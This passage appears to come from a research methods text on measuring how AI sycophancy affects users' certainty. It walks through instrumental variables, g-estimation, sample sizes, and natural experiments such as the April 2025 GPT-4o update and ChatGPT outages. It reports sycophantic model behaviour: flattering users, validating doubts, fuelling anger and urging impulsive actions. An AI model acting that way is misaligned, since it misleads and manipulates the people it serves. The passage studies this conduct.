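The researchers would also have to decide which replies to count. The AI's opening message was a scripted greeting and its last was usually a goodbye, so neither should count toward the rate. Many other replies may take no clear side. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o sort replies into explicit endorsement, explicit non-endorsement, implicit endorsement and neutral. Two human annotators agreed on 84 percent of replies when choosing between the two explicit categories, but on only 49 percent when choosing among all four.

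The main measure therefore leaves out implicit and neutral replies. This can exclude many replies. When GPT-4o answered general advice questions, 79 percent of its replies were implicit or neutral. If an AI explicitly endorses the user in three of six replies and takes no clear side in the others, its endorsement rate is 50 percent when all replies are counted but 100 percent when only explicit ones are.

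The live chat has only two versions, both close to the extremes, so even these data can't show whether going from 10 to 50 percent endorsement matters as much as going from 50 to 90. A neutral version wouldn't necessarily provide a midpoint, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A version that openly endorses some of the user's actions and criticises others might work better.

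### How many users a trial needs

The sample size depends on the assignment effect, which is ψ times the first stage. With n users in two equal groups, the standard error of the difference in average outcomes is 2σ/√n. Here σ is the residual standard deviation, meaning how much users' outcomes vary for reasons other than the dose. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result in a two-sided 5 percent test, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

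n = 4σ² × 2.80² / (ψ × first stage)².

Suppose the residual standard deviation is 25 points and the outcome differs by 10 points between no agreement and complete agreement because of the AI's behaviour. A first stage of 0.20 then produces an assignment effect of 2 points, and the trial needs 4 × 625 × 7.84 / 4 = 4,900 users.

| First stage | Assignment effect | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.0 points | 1,225 |
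| 0.20 | 2.0 points | 4,900 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 point | 19,600 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 points | 78,400 |

Halving the first stage quadruples the number of users needed, so it is worth spending time making the versions clearly different before recruiting anyone, provided that they differ in agreement and little else.

These sample sizes count users, because scoring a thousand more replies from the same people measures their dose better but doesn't add people whose certainty can be compared. Measuring certainty at the start of the month helps more. If it correlates at 0.7 with certainty at the end, adjusting for it roughly halves the residual variance and reduces the number of users needed from 4,900 to about 2,500. Unequal groups increase the number needed. Without that adjustment, a company that tries a new version on only one user in twenty would need about 25,800 users in total.

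A trial of this size can detect an effect but not measure it precisely. With 4,900 users and an estimate of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 17. Narrowing it to between 8 and 12 would take about 60,000 users.

Dropout can distort the estimate more than a small sample does. In the live chat, participants with the sycophantic AI were 13 percent more inclined to use it again, so in a month-long trial the less agreeable version might lose more people. Suppose half of the assertive users with the less agreeable version quit in the four-group example. Among those who remain, average certainty with that version falls from 55 to 51.3 and average dose from 0.50 to 0.47. The estimate rises from 10 to 24 because the two versions no longer have the same mix of people. Researchers should therefore try to measure everyone they assigned, including people who have stopped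 using the AI. Kirk and colleagues kept 91 percent of treated participants to the final session and found no difference in dropout between groups.

### Is the assignment effect enough?

A company choosing between two versions needs only the assignment effect, which doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction. If the new version is warmer and wordier as well as more agreeable, users will get all of those changes together, so the company wants their combined effect.

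The assignment effect is less useful for predicting what a third version would do. Suppose the company has tested versions with agreement rates of 50 and 70 percent and found a difference of 2 points in certainty. Its engineers then build a version that agrees 62 percent of the time. An estimate of 10 per unit for ψ implies that users of this version would be 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 points more certain than users of the 50 percent version. The confidence interval for ψ, 3 to 17, gives a range of 0.4 to 2.0 points for this prediction.

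To make this prediction, the company only has to measure how often the new version agrees with people, and a few hundred users would probably be enough for that. Detecting a difference of 1.2 points directly would take another trial with about 13,600 users.

A better objection is that the company could randomise users among several settings and interpolate between the results. The curves from Kirk and colleagues already give an estimate for λ = 0.25 without anyone having to score a transcript. But interpolation only works for the same model with the same steering vector, so it can't be used for another company's chatbot, which has no λ.

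Kirk and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to place current products on their curve. They collected replies from 100 models to 100 test prompts, had a language model score the replies for relationship-seeking, and compared the scores with those of the steered Llama. The median model released in 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, not far below the setting that produced the most attachment. Applying the trial's results to those models assumes that two AIs with the same relationship-seeking score affect people in the same way, whatever else differs between them. This assumption is at least as strong as the exclusion restriction, and anyone who applies the trial's results to another model has to make it, even though the trial itself doesn't need a measured dose.

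Predictions are safest for doses between those in the trial. The same calculation puts a version that agrees 90 percent of the time 4 points above the 50 percent version, but only if the straight line continues past 70 percent. Kirk and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because attachment was lower at an intensity of 1 than at 0.5, although anyone who had tested only up to 0.5 would have expected it to be higher.

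## Updates, outages and other events as instruments

Few people take part in trials, but the chatbots they use keep changing for reasons unrelated to them. An event of this kind could replace a trial's random assignment if it changed how often the AI agrees with people and affected them in no other way. Most events don't meet these conditions, and some fall far short. Many also reach everyone at once, leaving no comparison group.

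### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

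The update is attractive as an instrument because of its timing. OpenAI picked the date for its own reasons and didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users therefore couldn't join or leave ChatGPT in anticipation, and nothing about an individual user affected when the new version arrived.

But every ChatGPT user got the update within about a day, so the natural comparison is between the same people before and after. The new version ran at full strength from Friday until late Sunday, which is mostly a weekend, and people probably ask a chatbot different things at weekends. The weekend before is a poor comparison because it was Easter. A researcher would do better to use several ordinary weekends and to add users of another chatbot, who show how certainty would have changed anyway. With invented numbers:

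| | Ordinary weekend | Update weekend | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users: agreement rate | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| ChatGPT users: certainty | 60.0 | 62.5 | +2.5 |
| Other chatbot's users: agreement rate | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Other chatbot's users: certainty | 58.0 | 59.0 | +1.0 |

Comparing only ChatGPT users before and after the update gives 2.5 / 0.15 = 16.7. Subtracting the one-point rise in certainty among the other users gives 1.5 / 0.15 = 10. In g-estimation, 10 is the value of ψ at which average H(ψ) rises equally in both groups, by 1 point. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups' certainty would have changed equally without the update.

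The estimate depends heavily on that assumption because there was only one event. Data on a million users would make the averages very precise, but all of those users would share a single random assignment. If something else that weekend raised ChatGPT users' certainty by half a point, such as a news story about how well the product performs, the true effect would be 6.7 instead of 10, and a larger sample would not reveal the mistake.

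The update also changed more than how much the model agreed with users. OpenAI had combined several changes meant as improvements, including to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. Any effects these changes had through agreement are not a problem for the analysis, but better memory or more recent facts could directly make users more certain. Many users also found the flattery so excessive that the model became unusable, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), and people who know that a chatbot is flattering them may discount everything it tells them.

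The cleanest instrument in this episode was OpenAI's pre-launch A/B test, which outsiders never saw. A small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and OpenAI compared ratings, preferences between replies and usage. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, which helped persuade the company to launch. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. If it had also asked both groups how certain they were and scored their transcripts for agreement, it could have estimated ψ without relying on weekends or on another company's users.

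No study seems to have used the update as an instrument yet. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among 30 changes to AI companions, but the paper's statistical analysis covers people's reactions to disruption in general.

### Withdrawals and replacements

For 19 of those changes, Do and colleagues collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities devoted to the affected products, posted from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Three unrelated communities, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, served as controls for general trends. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10 percent and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6 percent. Compared with other changes, those that removed or restricted something people relied on for their relationship with the AI immediately raised the odds of suicidal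 expression by a further 46 percent and of loneliness by a further 35 percent.

This is a serious problem for using a withdrawal as an instrument. When a company removes a model that people think of as a friend, they may become anxious because they lost it, even if the replacement agrees with them just as often. The exclusion restriction then fails, because the withdrawal affects people other than by changing how often the model agrees with them. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because the catalogue includes a change only if it drew a documented negative reaction or cut off users' access entirely, so events were selected partly on the outcome.

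The April update looks better in this respect. Do and colleagues classify it as a change that left the relationship intact, since users kept the same model and features. But their two-week window would suit it poorly because about ten of the fourteen days would fall after the rollback.

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 was a much messier instrument. Users complained that the new model lacked the rapport they had built with the old one, and OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. After that, which model a person used depended on whether they paid and how much they missed GPT-4o, both of which could easily affect attachment.

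It is also hard to tell which behaviour changed when one model replaces another. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's full retirement in January 2026, thousands of users protested that newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent the same scripted messages to three OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and had an automated judge score 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

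| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy is not statistically significant. On these scores, a researcher who used the replacement as an instrument for empathy would have almost no first stage, and two other behaviours also changed with the replacement. All the scores come from one automated tool, EmpathyC. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, so the full model may score differently.

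Launches have the same drawback. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in trend across 137,154 Reddit posts around twelve major model releases. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for mental health support, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But that launch also changed who could use the model and how. Reddit users quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) were excited that it was free and impatient for the voice and camera features. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim and note that posts show what people find worth posting about.

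An update can also change who writes public posts and reviews, which limits their use as outcomes. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links each review of Character.AI, a companion app, to the version live that day, but doesn't follow individual users. If a bad update prompts angry users to write reviews, the average review gets worse even if no one's opinion has changed.

### Staged rollouts and default settings

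A company that releases an update to some users before others creates a comparison group. If it picks the first users at random, the rollout is a randomised trial for as long as it lasts. If it starts with paying customers or with one country, the researcher has to compare users within those groups, and the order in which those users get the update must be as good as random.

The speed of rollouts is the main practical obstacle. The April rollout took about a day, so early and late users differed by at most a day of exposure. That might be enough to study a decision someone makes in the same hour, but it is hardly enough to study attachment. Outsiders also don't know who got the update first.

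Default settings could be better instruments because they last. After the April rollback, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, and in October 2025 it announced a version with an optional personality closer to GPT-4o's. The personality a user picks can't serve as an instrument because it reflects that user's preferences, but the default could because the company sets it.

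Suppose a company makes its default personality blunter for accounts opened from 1 June. People who joined in late May and early June should be similar, unless the company advertised the change and attracted different kinds of users. The instrument is the default at sign-up, even for users who later change it. If the blunter default lowers the agreement rate by 0.20 among people who keep it, and half switch straight back to the old personality, the first stage is a reduction of 0.10. Excluding those who switched would bias the comparison, since they are probably the people who like agreement most. The exclusion restriction may still fail, because changing the default personality will usually alter warmth as well as agreement.

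### Automatic routing

Some products choose a model message by message. ChatGPT, for example, introduced a system that redirects sensitive conversations, particularly those involving emotional distress, to reasoning models. This routing is a poor instrument because it shares causes with the outcome. The company's software chooses the model, but it bases the choice on what the user has written. Distressed people therefore get a reasoning model more often, and their outcomes would have differed from other users' whichever model replied.

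A risk score may solve this problem if the system redirects every message that scores above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 70, messages that score 69 and 71 are nearly the same, so comparing messages close to the cutoff is almost like random assignment. The comparison covers only a narrow set of messages, and only the company has the scores. Being redirected to another model can also affect people directly. One Reddit user in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* complained that ChatGPT ignored the model they had picked, and such irritation can affect the outcome separately from the AI behaviour being studied.

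### A model chosen by an employer or school

Employees and pupils often have to use whichever AI their institution bought, so the choice reflects the institution's preferences rather than their own. A school that buys a blunt AI tutor may also have stricter teachers, so comparing pupils across schools would confuse the tutor's effect with the teachers'. Following the same pupils when their school changes supplier is better, especially if the school switched because a contract ran out. The switch still replaces the whole model, including its accuracy and speed.

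A newer model does not necessarily mean a different dose of the behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. So a researcher has to measure the first stage for each switch.

Random assignment within one employer solves the comparison problem. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba. The analysis used assigned access to an AI assistant as an instrument for using it. Using the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.18 points on a five-point scale and cut the share of dissatisfied customers by 5.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 35 percent. These effects are about four times the assignment effects, which implies a first stage of roughly a quarter. The analysis has the structure this method needs, but its dose is use of the assistant rather than a behaviour such as agreement.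 To study agreement, Alibaba would have to give all its service agents an assistant and vary how often the assistant agreed with them.

### Outages

Outages often start at times unrelated to users' behaviour, which makes them useful as instruments. On 19 February 2025, ChatGPT began failing at 9:48 a.m. Pacific time and recovered at 11:19. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) attributes the failure to a misconfigured internal experiment that set off a surge in traffic, which no user could have caused or foreseen. Who lost access was less random, because the company cut off free users first to stabilise the system. An outage that begins when too many people log on would be a worse instrument, since whatever sent them to the chatbot could also affect the outcome.

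Finance researchers have already used outages this way. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading fell significantly when ChatGPT was down. Singapore Management University, where Cheng works, reports that the drop on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 percent of average volume over eight major outages between February and August 2023. The effect was stronger for companies with news just before or during an outage, which is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to digest the news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) also uses outages as a natural experiment, to examine whether AI leads small investors to trade alike.

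An outage cannot isolate the effect of agreement or verbosity, because it changes whether people use the AI at all. Suppose a user normally gets ten replies a day, totalling 350 words, and seven of them agree with her. After a day without the chatbot, her certainty is 0.7 points lower. An analyst could report an effect of 0.1 points per agreeing reply, 0.07 per reply of any kind or 0.2 per hundred words. All three are calculated from the same 0.7-point drop, and the outage gives no reason to prefer one. If the dose is her agreement rate over the month, the first stage is very weak, since her replies on other days agree as often as before.

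Losing the service can also be upsetting in itself. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, which analyses Reddit discussions of the December 2024 outage, describes emotional attachment as part of people's dependence on ChatGPT.

### Italy's ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Two teams used GitHub, where people store and share code, to study how the ban affected programmers' work.

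| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | four workdays before and after | eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Overall output | no significant change | 6.4% lower |
| Less experienced programmers | more active at first | lost the most productivity |

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found that less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce some output on each of the first two workdays of the ban. They suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing these programmers down with its errors or distracting them. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ban and argue that a few days is too short to capture how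 software development works. That is plausible, but the studies also measure output differently and use different comparison countries, and such choices can decide the result when the evidence comes from one ban in one country.

The ban's effect on use is also unclear. Other AI tools stayed available, including GitHub's coding assistant. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and in use of the anonymity network Tor. Bonabi and colleagues think such workarounds made little difference. GitHub's records don't show who used ChatGPT, so both teams estimate the effect of losing official access. This is an assignment effect with an unknown first stage.

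Investors, at least, seem to have thought that access mattered. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that share prices of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9 percent worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. This finding also concerns access to ChatGPT, so it doesn't help a company decide how agreeable its model should be.

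### Users' own choices are not instruments

The model a user chooses often predicts the dose strongly, but the user's preferences affect both that choice and the outcome. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed that ChatGPT praised everything and found that Claude or Gemini criticised the same work. Someone who moves to a blunter model after such a test was probably wary of praise already.

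Prompting style fails as an instrument for the same reason, since assertive people write more assertive prompts. It also breaks the exclusion restriction, because typing "I am convinced" may strengthen a person's conviction before the AI replies, and wording a claim as a question may weaken it. Researchers could remove the first problem by randomly telling some users to ask questions, but the second would remain.

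### What outsiders could do

Parikh and colleagues propose systematically using policy and version changes as natural experiments. When a platform alters its safety filters or a government passes an AI law, researchers could use the resulting shift in exposure to estimate effects on health. They would also compare countries with different rules. This approach seems most promising for estimating the effects of access and overall use. To study a single behaviour, researchers need to measure it before and after the change, but companies hold most of the transcripts. Parikh and colleagues therefore want mandatory data-sharing, along with registries of AI exposure modelled on those for drug side effects.

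Until then, users can supply some of the data themselves. European law gives people the right to a copy of the data a platform holds on them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users filled in a survey and donated their conversation histories, which record when each message was sent and which model replied. The message dates would distinguish two versions of GPT-4o that the model label may not separate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows that such files also record when ChatGPT stored a memory about the user, which fills part of the gap in outsiders' records.

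Researchers can measure the dose for a past event from donated chats, but not the outcome, because it is too late to ask users how certain they felt on 26 April 2025. To use the next unannounced update, a research group would need a panel of people who are already answering weekly questions when it arrives. The panel would need far more than 300 people, since even a randomised trial with a first stage of 0.20 needs thousands.

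The table ranks the candidates by how well they could isolate the effect of agreement, starting with the best.

| Candidate | What it moves | Main weakness | What an outsider could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test or rollout in random order | Agreement and whatever else the version changes | Often short | Nothing without the company's help |
| New default for new accounts | Agreement, usually warmth too | May attract different people | Donated chats; first chat as a rough sign-up date |
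| Unannounced update for everyone | Agreement and other behaviours | A single event with no untouched users of the product | Dates and donated chats; outcomes only from an existing panel |
| Employer or school changes supplier | The whole model | Institutions differ | Surveys and logs, with the institution's consent |
| Announced replacement or withdrawal | The whole model | The loss itself affects people | Dates, public posts, reviews, donated chats |
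| Automatic routing | The model for some messages | Depends on what the user wrote | Model labels in donated chats, but no risk scores |
| Outage or national ban | Whether people use the AI | Cannot separate one behaviour from another | Status pages, GitHub activity, market data |
| User's choice of model | The whole model | Shares causes with the outcome | Donated chats and surveys |
| User's prompting style | Agreement | Shares causes with the outcome and affects it directly | Donated chats |

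## When the instrument changes several behaviours at once

Even an instrument far more precise than an outage can change several things about an AI. An instruction to agree more may also make replies longer, warmer and less accurate, and may keep people chatting for longer. If any of these changes affects certainty other than through agreement, the exclusion restriction fails. This condition is the hardest to meet here, because neither random assignment nor the transcripts can rule out such an effect.

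Steering vectors can also change several behaviours at once. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering a model away from sycophancy made it less agreeable in general. On one class of opinion questions, agreement with two opposing positions fell by 92 and 75 percent. Agreement with correct statements of hard fact also fell, by 20 percent. Tests that present only the wrong side of a topic would not have detected this, because the model hardly ever agreed with false statements of fact even before steering.

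In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering the model Qwen3-30B along a direction for sycophantic agreement changed how soon it gave in to users, but barely changed its genuine agreement and didn't change its praise. Researchers may therefore be able to build versions that differ in undeserved agreement but not in flattery, though a trial would still have to check whether they also differ in length, warmth and accuracy.

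### Side effects and consequences of the dose

Some of the extra changes do no harm. Suppose people enjoy agreement, so they chat for longer, and the longer chats make them more certain:

version → agreement → time spent chatting → certainty

The extra certainty is part of what agreement does to people. An analysis that counts only agreement gives the right answer, because the whole path runs through agreement. But suppose the version writes longer replies whether or not it agrees, and people find long replies convincing:

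version → reply length → certainty

This path bypasses agreement, so the analysis wrongly credits agreement with the effect of length.

A change in reply length is a side effect of the instruction, rather than a consequence of agreement, if it would remain when agreement stayed the same. Researchers can partly test this by sending both versions messages that offer nothing to agree with, such as a request for a recipe. If the new version's replies to these messages are also longer, the instruction lengthens replies directly. A change can also be both. Disagreement usually needs reasons, so an agreeable version might write less on contested points and more everywhere else.

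Fresh and Shin warn that a prompt meant to increase empathy may also change the length of a conversation, its emotional intensity, and the user's engagement and trust. They probably overstate the danger. If people trust the AI because it was empathetic, that trust is part of empathy's effect.

Whether a loss of accuracy is part of the dose or a side effect depends on how researchers define the dose. An AI that agrees with a false claim is wrong by definition, so that error is part of agreeing. If the same instruction also makes the AI careless about facts the user never mentioned, that carelessness is a side effect.

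### How a small side effect becomes a large bias

Let α (alpha) be the direct effect, meaning the number of points that the more agreeable version adds to certainty by routes other than agreement. The difference in average certainty between the two versions is then

assignment effect = ψ × first stage + α.

The instrumental estimate divides this by the first stage, which gives

estimate = ψ + α / first stage.

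The bias is the direct effect divided by the first stage. With a true ψ of 10 and a first stage of 0.20, a direct effect of 1 point of certainty raises the estimate to 10 + 1/0.20 = 15. With a first stage of 0.05, it raises the estimate to 30.

A stronger instruction may not reduce the bias. If it doubles both the first stage and the side effect, the bias stays at 2/0.40 = 5. The bias shrinks only if the side effect grows more slowly than the first stage, and sometimes the side effect grows faster. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that a Qwen model began to break down under some forms of steering at the highest strength, so changes in sycophancy were mixed up with the effects of the breakdown.

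The painkiller study that Hernán and Robins re-examined shows how a small direct effect of the instrument could produce a large error in the estimate. The instrument was the class of drug in the doctor's previous prescription, a stand-in for the doctor's preference. The instrumental estimate was 1.81 fewer bleeds per 100 patients and the randomised trial's was 0.47 fewer, a gap of 1.34. Multiplying that gap by the first stage of 0.228 gives about 0.3 per 100, so a direct effect of 3 fewer bleeds per 1,000 patients could explain the whole gap. (The estimates are for patients with arthritis, but the first stage is for all patients, since the study didn't report one for arthritis alone.) If doctors who favoured the newer painkillers also prescribed stomach-protecting medicines more often, those medicines could plausibly have an effect of that size.

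The data can't confirm this explanation. The association between preference for the newer drugs and less bleeding was unexpectedly strong, which could be due to a second route to the outcome or to a very protective drug. Doctors who favoured the newer drugs may also have had higher-risk patients, which would push the estimate the other way.

Hernán and Robins also cite a result that, in linear models, strong confounding guarantees that an instrument is only weakly correlated with the dose, because the confounders leave it little variation to explain. If users' own habits largely determine how much agreement they get, the version can't account for much of it. The studies with the worst confounding are therefore likely to magnify side effects the most.

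### Treating the side effect as a second dose

If researchers can measure the side effect, they can estimate how much it and agreement each affect people. Suppose they run a trial with three versions and measure reply length in hundreds of words. Going from no agreement to complete agreement adds 10 points of certainty, and every extra hundred words adds 2.

Let B be the average reply length and φ (phi) its effect. The analyst now subtracts two supposed effects:

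H(ψ, φ) = Y − ψA − φB.

| Version | Agreement | Length | Average certainty | H(15, 0) | H(10, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 2.0 | 55 | 47.5 | 46 |
| More agreeable | 0.70 | 2.5 | 58 | 47.5 | 46 |
| Longer replies | 0.50 | 3.5 | 58 | 50.5 | 46 |

An analyst who has only the ordinary and more agreeable versions, and counts only agreement, gets 3 / 0.20 = 15. The extra fifty words added 1 of the 3 points, and dividing by the first stage of 0.20 turned that point into 5 of the 15. H(15, 0) is equal in those two versions, so the error doesn't show until the analyst includes the version with longer replies.

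With all three versions, H must have the same average everywhere. Comparing each of the other versions with the ordinary one gives two equations:

0.20ψ + 0.5φ = 3

0ψ + 1.5φ = 3.

The equation for longer replies gives φ = 2. Putting that into the equation for the more agreeable version leaves 0.20ψ = 2, so ψ = 10.

Epidemiologists do the same thing in multivariable Mendelian randomisation, where genetic variants may affect several exposures at once. *An examination of multivariable Mendelian randomization* (Sanderson, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2018) states that researchers need at least as many instruments as exposures, and that the model must include every exposure through which the instruments affect the outcome. A chatbot trial therefore needs at least one more version of the chatbot for each behaviour beyond the first.

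The versions must also change the behaviours in different proportions. *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations* (2023) describes this condition as the absence of perfect collinearity. Suppose the third version is a stronger form of the more agreeable one, with an agreement rate of 0.90 and 300 words per reply. Certainty rises by 6 points, and the new equation is 0.40ψ + 1.0φ = 6, which is the old one doubled. Both equations then hold for ψ = 10 and φ = 2, but also for ψ = 15 and φ = 0, or ψ = 5 and φ = 4.

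The steering vector in Kirk and colleagues' trial raised sycophancy along with relationship-seeking. If the two behaviours rise in step, the trial's five intensities of that vector can't separate their effects. Adding a second vector that changes only sycophancy might make it possible to separate them.

Versions that are almost proportional are nearly as bad. If the stronger version writes 310 words instead of 300, the equations have a single solution, 10 and 2, but a chance error of 0.2 points in that version's average certainty changes the estimates to 5 and 4. The same error in the version with longer replies would change them only to about 9.7 and 2.1. To estimate the effect of agreement equally precisely, the almost proportional design would need more than 100 times as many users. The ordinary F-statistic for each behaviour could be high in both designs. Sanderson and colleagues recommend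 a conditional F-statistic, which tests whether the instruments still predict each behaviour after accounting for the others.

Every behaviour that matters must be in the model. If the more agreeable version is also warmer, and the warmth adds 1 point, its average certainty is 59 and the two equations again give 15 as the effect of agreement. No one can prove that the list is complete. A reasonable approach is to compare the versions' transcripts on many features, then either model the features that differ most or rewrite the prompts until the versions match on them. Length is the easiest to match because both versions can have the same word limit.

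Adding a behaviour to the model can also change which effect it estimates. Suppose complete agreement adds 8 points directly and also makes people chat for two more hours a month, with each hour adding 1 point. The total effect of agreement is 10 points. An analysis that treats chatting time as a second dose estimates only the direct effect of 8. A company deciding how agreeable to make its chatbot probably wants the total effect, so it should leave consequences of agreement, such as chatting time, out of the model.

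These calculations also assume that everyone responds in the same way. *Interacting Treatments with Endogenous Takeup* (2023) cites a result by Bhuller and Sigstad on the conditions two-stage least squares requires when people respond differently. One condition, "no cross effects", roughly means that the variation used to estimate the effect of agreement must not, on balance, change reply length for particular kinds of people. Otherwise the estimate for agreement includes some of the effect of length.

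### When there are only two versions

A trial with two versions can sometimes supply a second equation if the first stage differs between groups of users. Suppose the more agreeable version raises agreement by 0.30 among people new to chatbots and by 0.10 among experienced users, and certainty rises by 4 points and 2 points. If ψ and the direct effect are the same in both groups, then

0.30ψ + α = 4

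0.10ψ + α = 2,

so ψ is 10 and the direct effect is 1 point. With equal numbers in each group, the simple ratio would have been 3 / 0.20 = 15.

Assuming the same direct effect in both groups is a strong assumption, because newcomers may well find a warm chatbot more impressive than experienced users do. The general idea is still used in g-estimation. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Linear and Log-Linear Structural Nested Mean Models* (2010), a doctoral thesis, develops estimators that drop the exclusion restriction and estimate the direct effect of a randomised treatment after adjusting for a variable that changes later.

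A simpler check uses a group with no first stage. If some people use the chatbot only for recipes and unit conversions, the new version hardly changes how often it agrees with them, so any effect on their certainty must come from something other than agreement.

### Comparing instruments with each other

When there are more instruments than doses, researchers can use the Sargan test to check whether the instruments all imply the same effect. In the three-version example, if agreement is the only dose counted, the test would reject in a large enough trial because no value of ψ makes all three averages equal.

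The test can miss invalid instruments that share a side effect, because their estimates can agree and still be wrong. For example, every prompt that raises agreement might also add warmth in the same proportion. The test can also reject when all the instruments are valid. *A Consistent Variance Estimator for 2SLS When Instruments Identify Different LATEs* (2018) points out that a rejection may occur because instruments are invalid or because effects differ between the people each instrument influences.

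A failed test also doesn't show which instruments are valid. *Semiparametric Efficient G-estimation with Invalid Instrumental Variables* (Sun, Liu and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) reviews two rules for identifying the effect anyway. The majority rule requires more than half of the instruments to be valid, in which case the median of their estimates is right. The plurality rule requires only that the valid instruments outnumber any group of invalid ones that imply the same wrong effect.

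| Estimates from five prompts | Majority rule (median) | Plurality rule (most common) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 14, 19 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 14, 17, 19 | 14 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 15 |

The case in the last row is a danger for AI research because prompts written by one team for one model could easily share a side effect, which would make the most common estimate wrong.

Sun and colleagues propose g-estimators that work without identifying which instruments are valid. The analyst states in advance the minimum number of valid instruments, and the method uses only comparisons that hold whichever ones those are. For example, a prompt might have two optional sentences, with a separate coin flip switching each one on or off. The second sentence also adds warmth, which raises certainty by 1 point, but the analyst knows only that at least one of the two sentences is a valid instrument.

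| Prompt | Agreement | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 0.50 | 55 |
| First only | 0.60 | 56 |
| Second only | 0.60 | 57 |
| Both | 0.80 | 59 |

Used as separate instruments, the first sentence gives an estimate of 10 and the second gives 16.7. The safe comparison measures how much the first sentence's effects grow when the second is present. Its effect on agreement grows from 0.10 to 0.20, and its effect on certainty from 1 point to 2. Dividing the extra point by the extra 0.10 gives an estimate of 10. The warmth cancels because the second sentence adds the same amount whether or not the first is there.

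This works only because the two sentences together raise agreement by more than the sum of their separate effects. As Sun and colleagues describe, the fewer instruments an analyst is willing to call valid, the stricter the requirements on how the instruments affect the dose. This trial would also need about 16 times as many users as a simple comparison of two versions with a first stage of 0.20.

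### Outcomes that agreement cannot affect

Researchers can also look for an effect where agreement shouldn't have one. Suppose users rate their certainty about a topic on which they never stated a view, so the AI had nothing to agree with. If the more agreeable version raises that certainty too, something else about it, such as a confident tone, is probably persuading people.

The outcome has to be one that the suspected side effects would change, or a null result means little. Typing speed would be a poor choice because it would probably stay the same however warm the AI is. Agreement itself must also have no effect on the outcome, which can be difficult to guarantee, since someone whose chatbot constantly agrees with them may become more confident about everything. Comparing certainty measured before the trial between versions tests the randomisation but not the exclusion restriction, because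 nothing the AI did later could have changed those measurements.

### Asking how large the side effect would have to be

When a side effect remains possible, the analyst can report what the estimate would be for each plausible size. Vancak and Sjölander (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of G-estimators to invalid instrumental variables*, do this by adding one term to the subtraction:

H(ψ, α) = Y − ψA − αZ.

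Once the analyst chooses α, g-estimation proceeds as usual. With a linear effect, the solution is the ordinary estimate minus the ratio of α to the first stage. Vancak and Sjölander prove that the true α cannot be determined from the data, so the analyst has to try a range of values.

This example uses the ordinary and more agreeable versions from the three-version example, with an assignment effect of 3 points and a first stage of 0.20. The intervals assume 4,900 users, a residual standard deviation of 25 and a precisely known first stage.

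| Direct effect α | Estimate of ψ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 | 13 to 27 |
| 0 | 15 | 8 to 22 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 to 17 |
| 2 | 5 | −2 to 12 |
| 3 | 0 | −7 to 7 |

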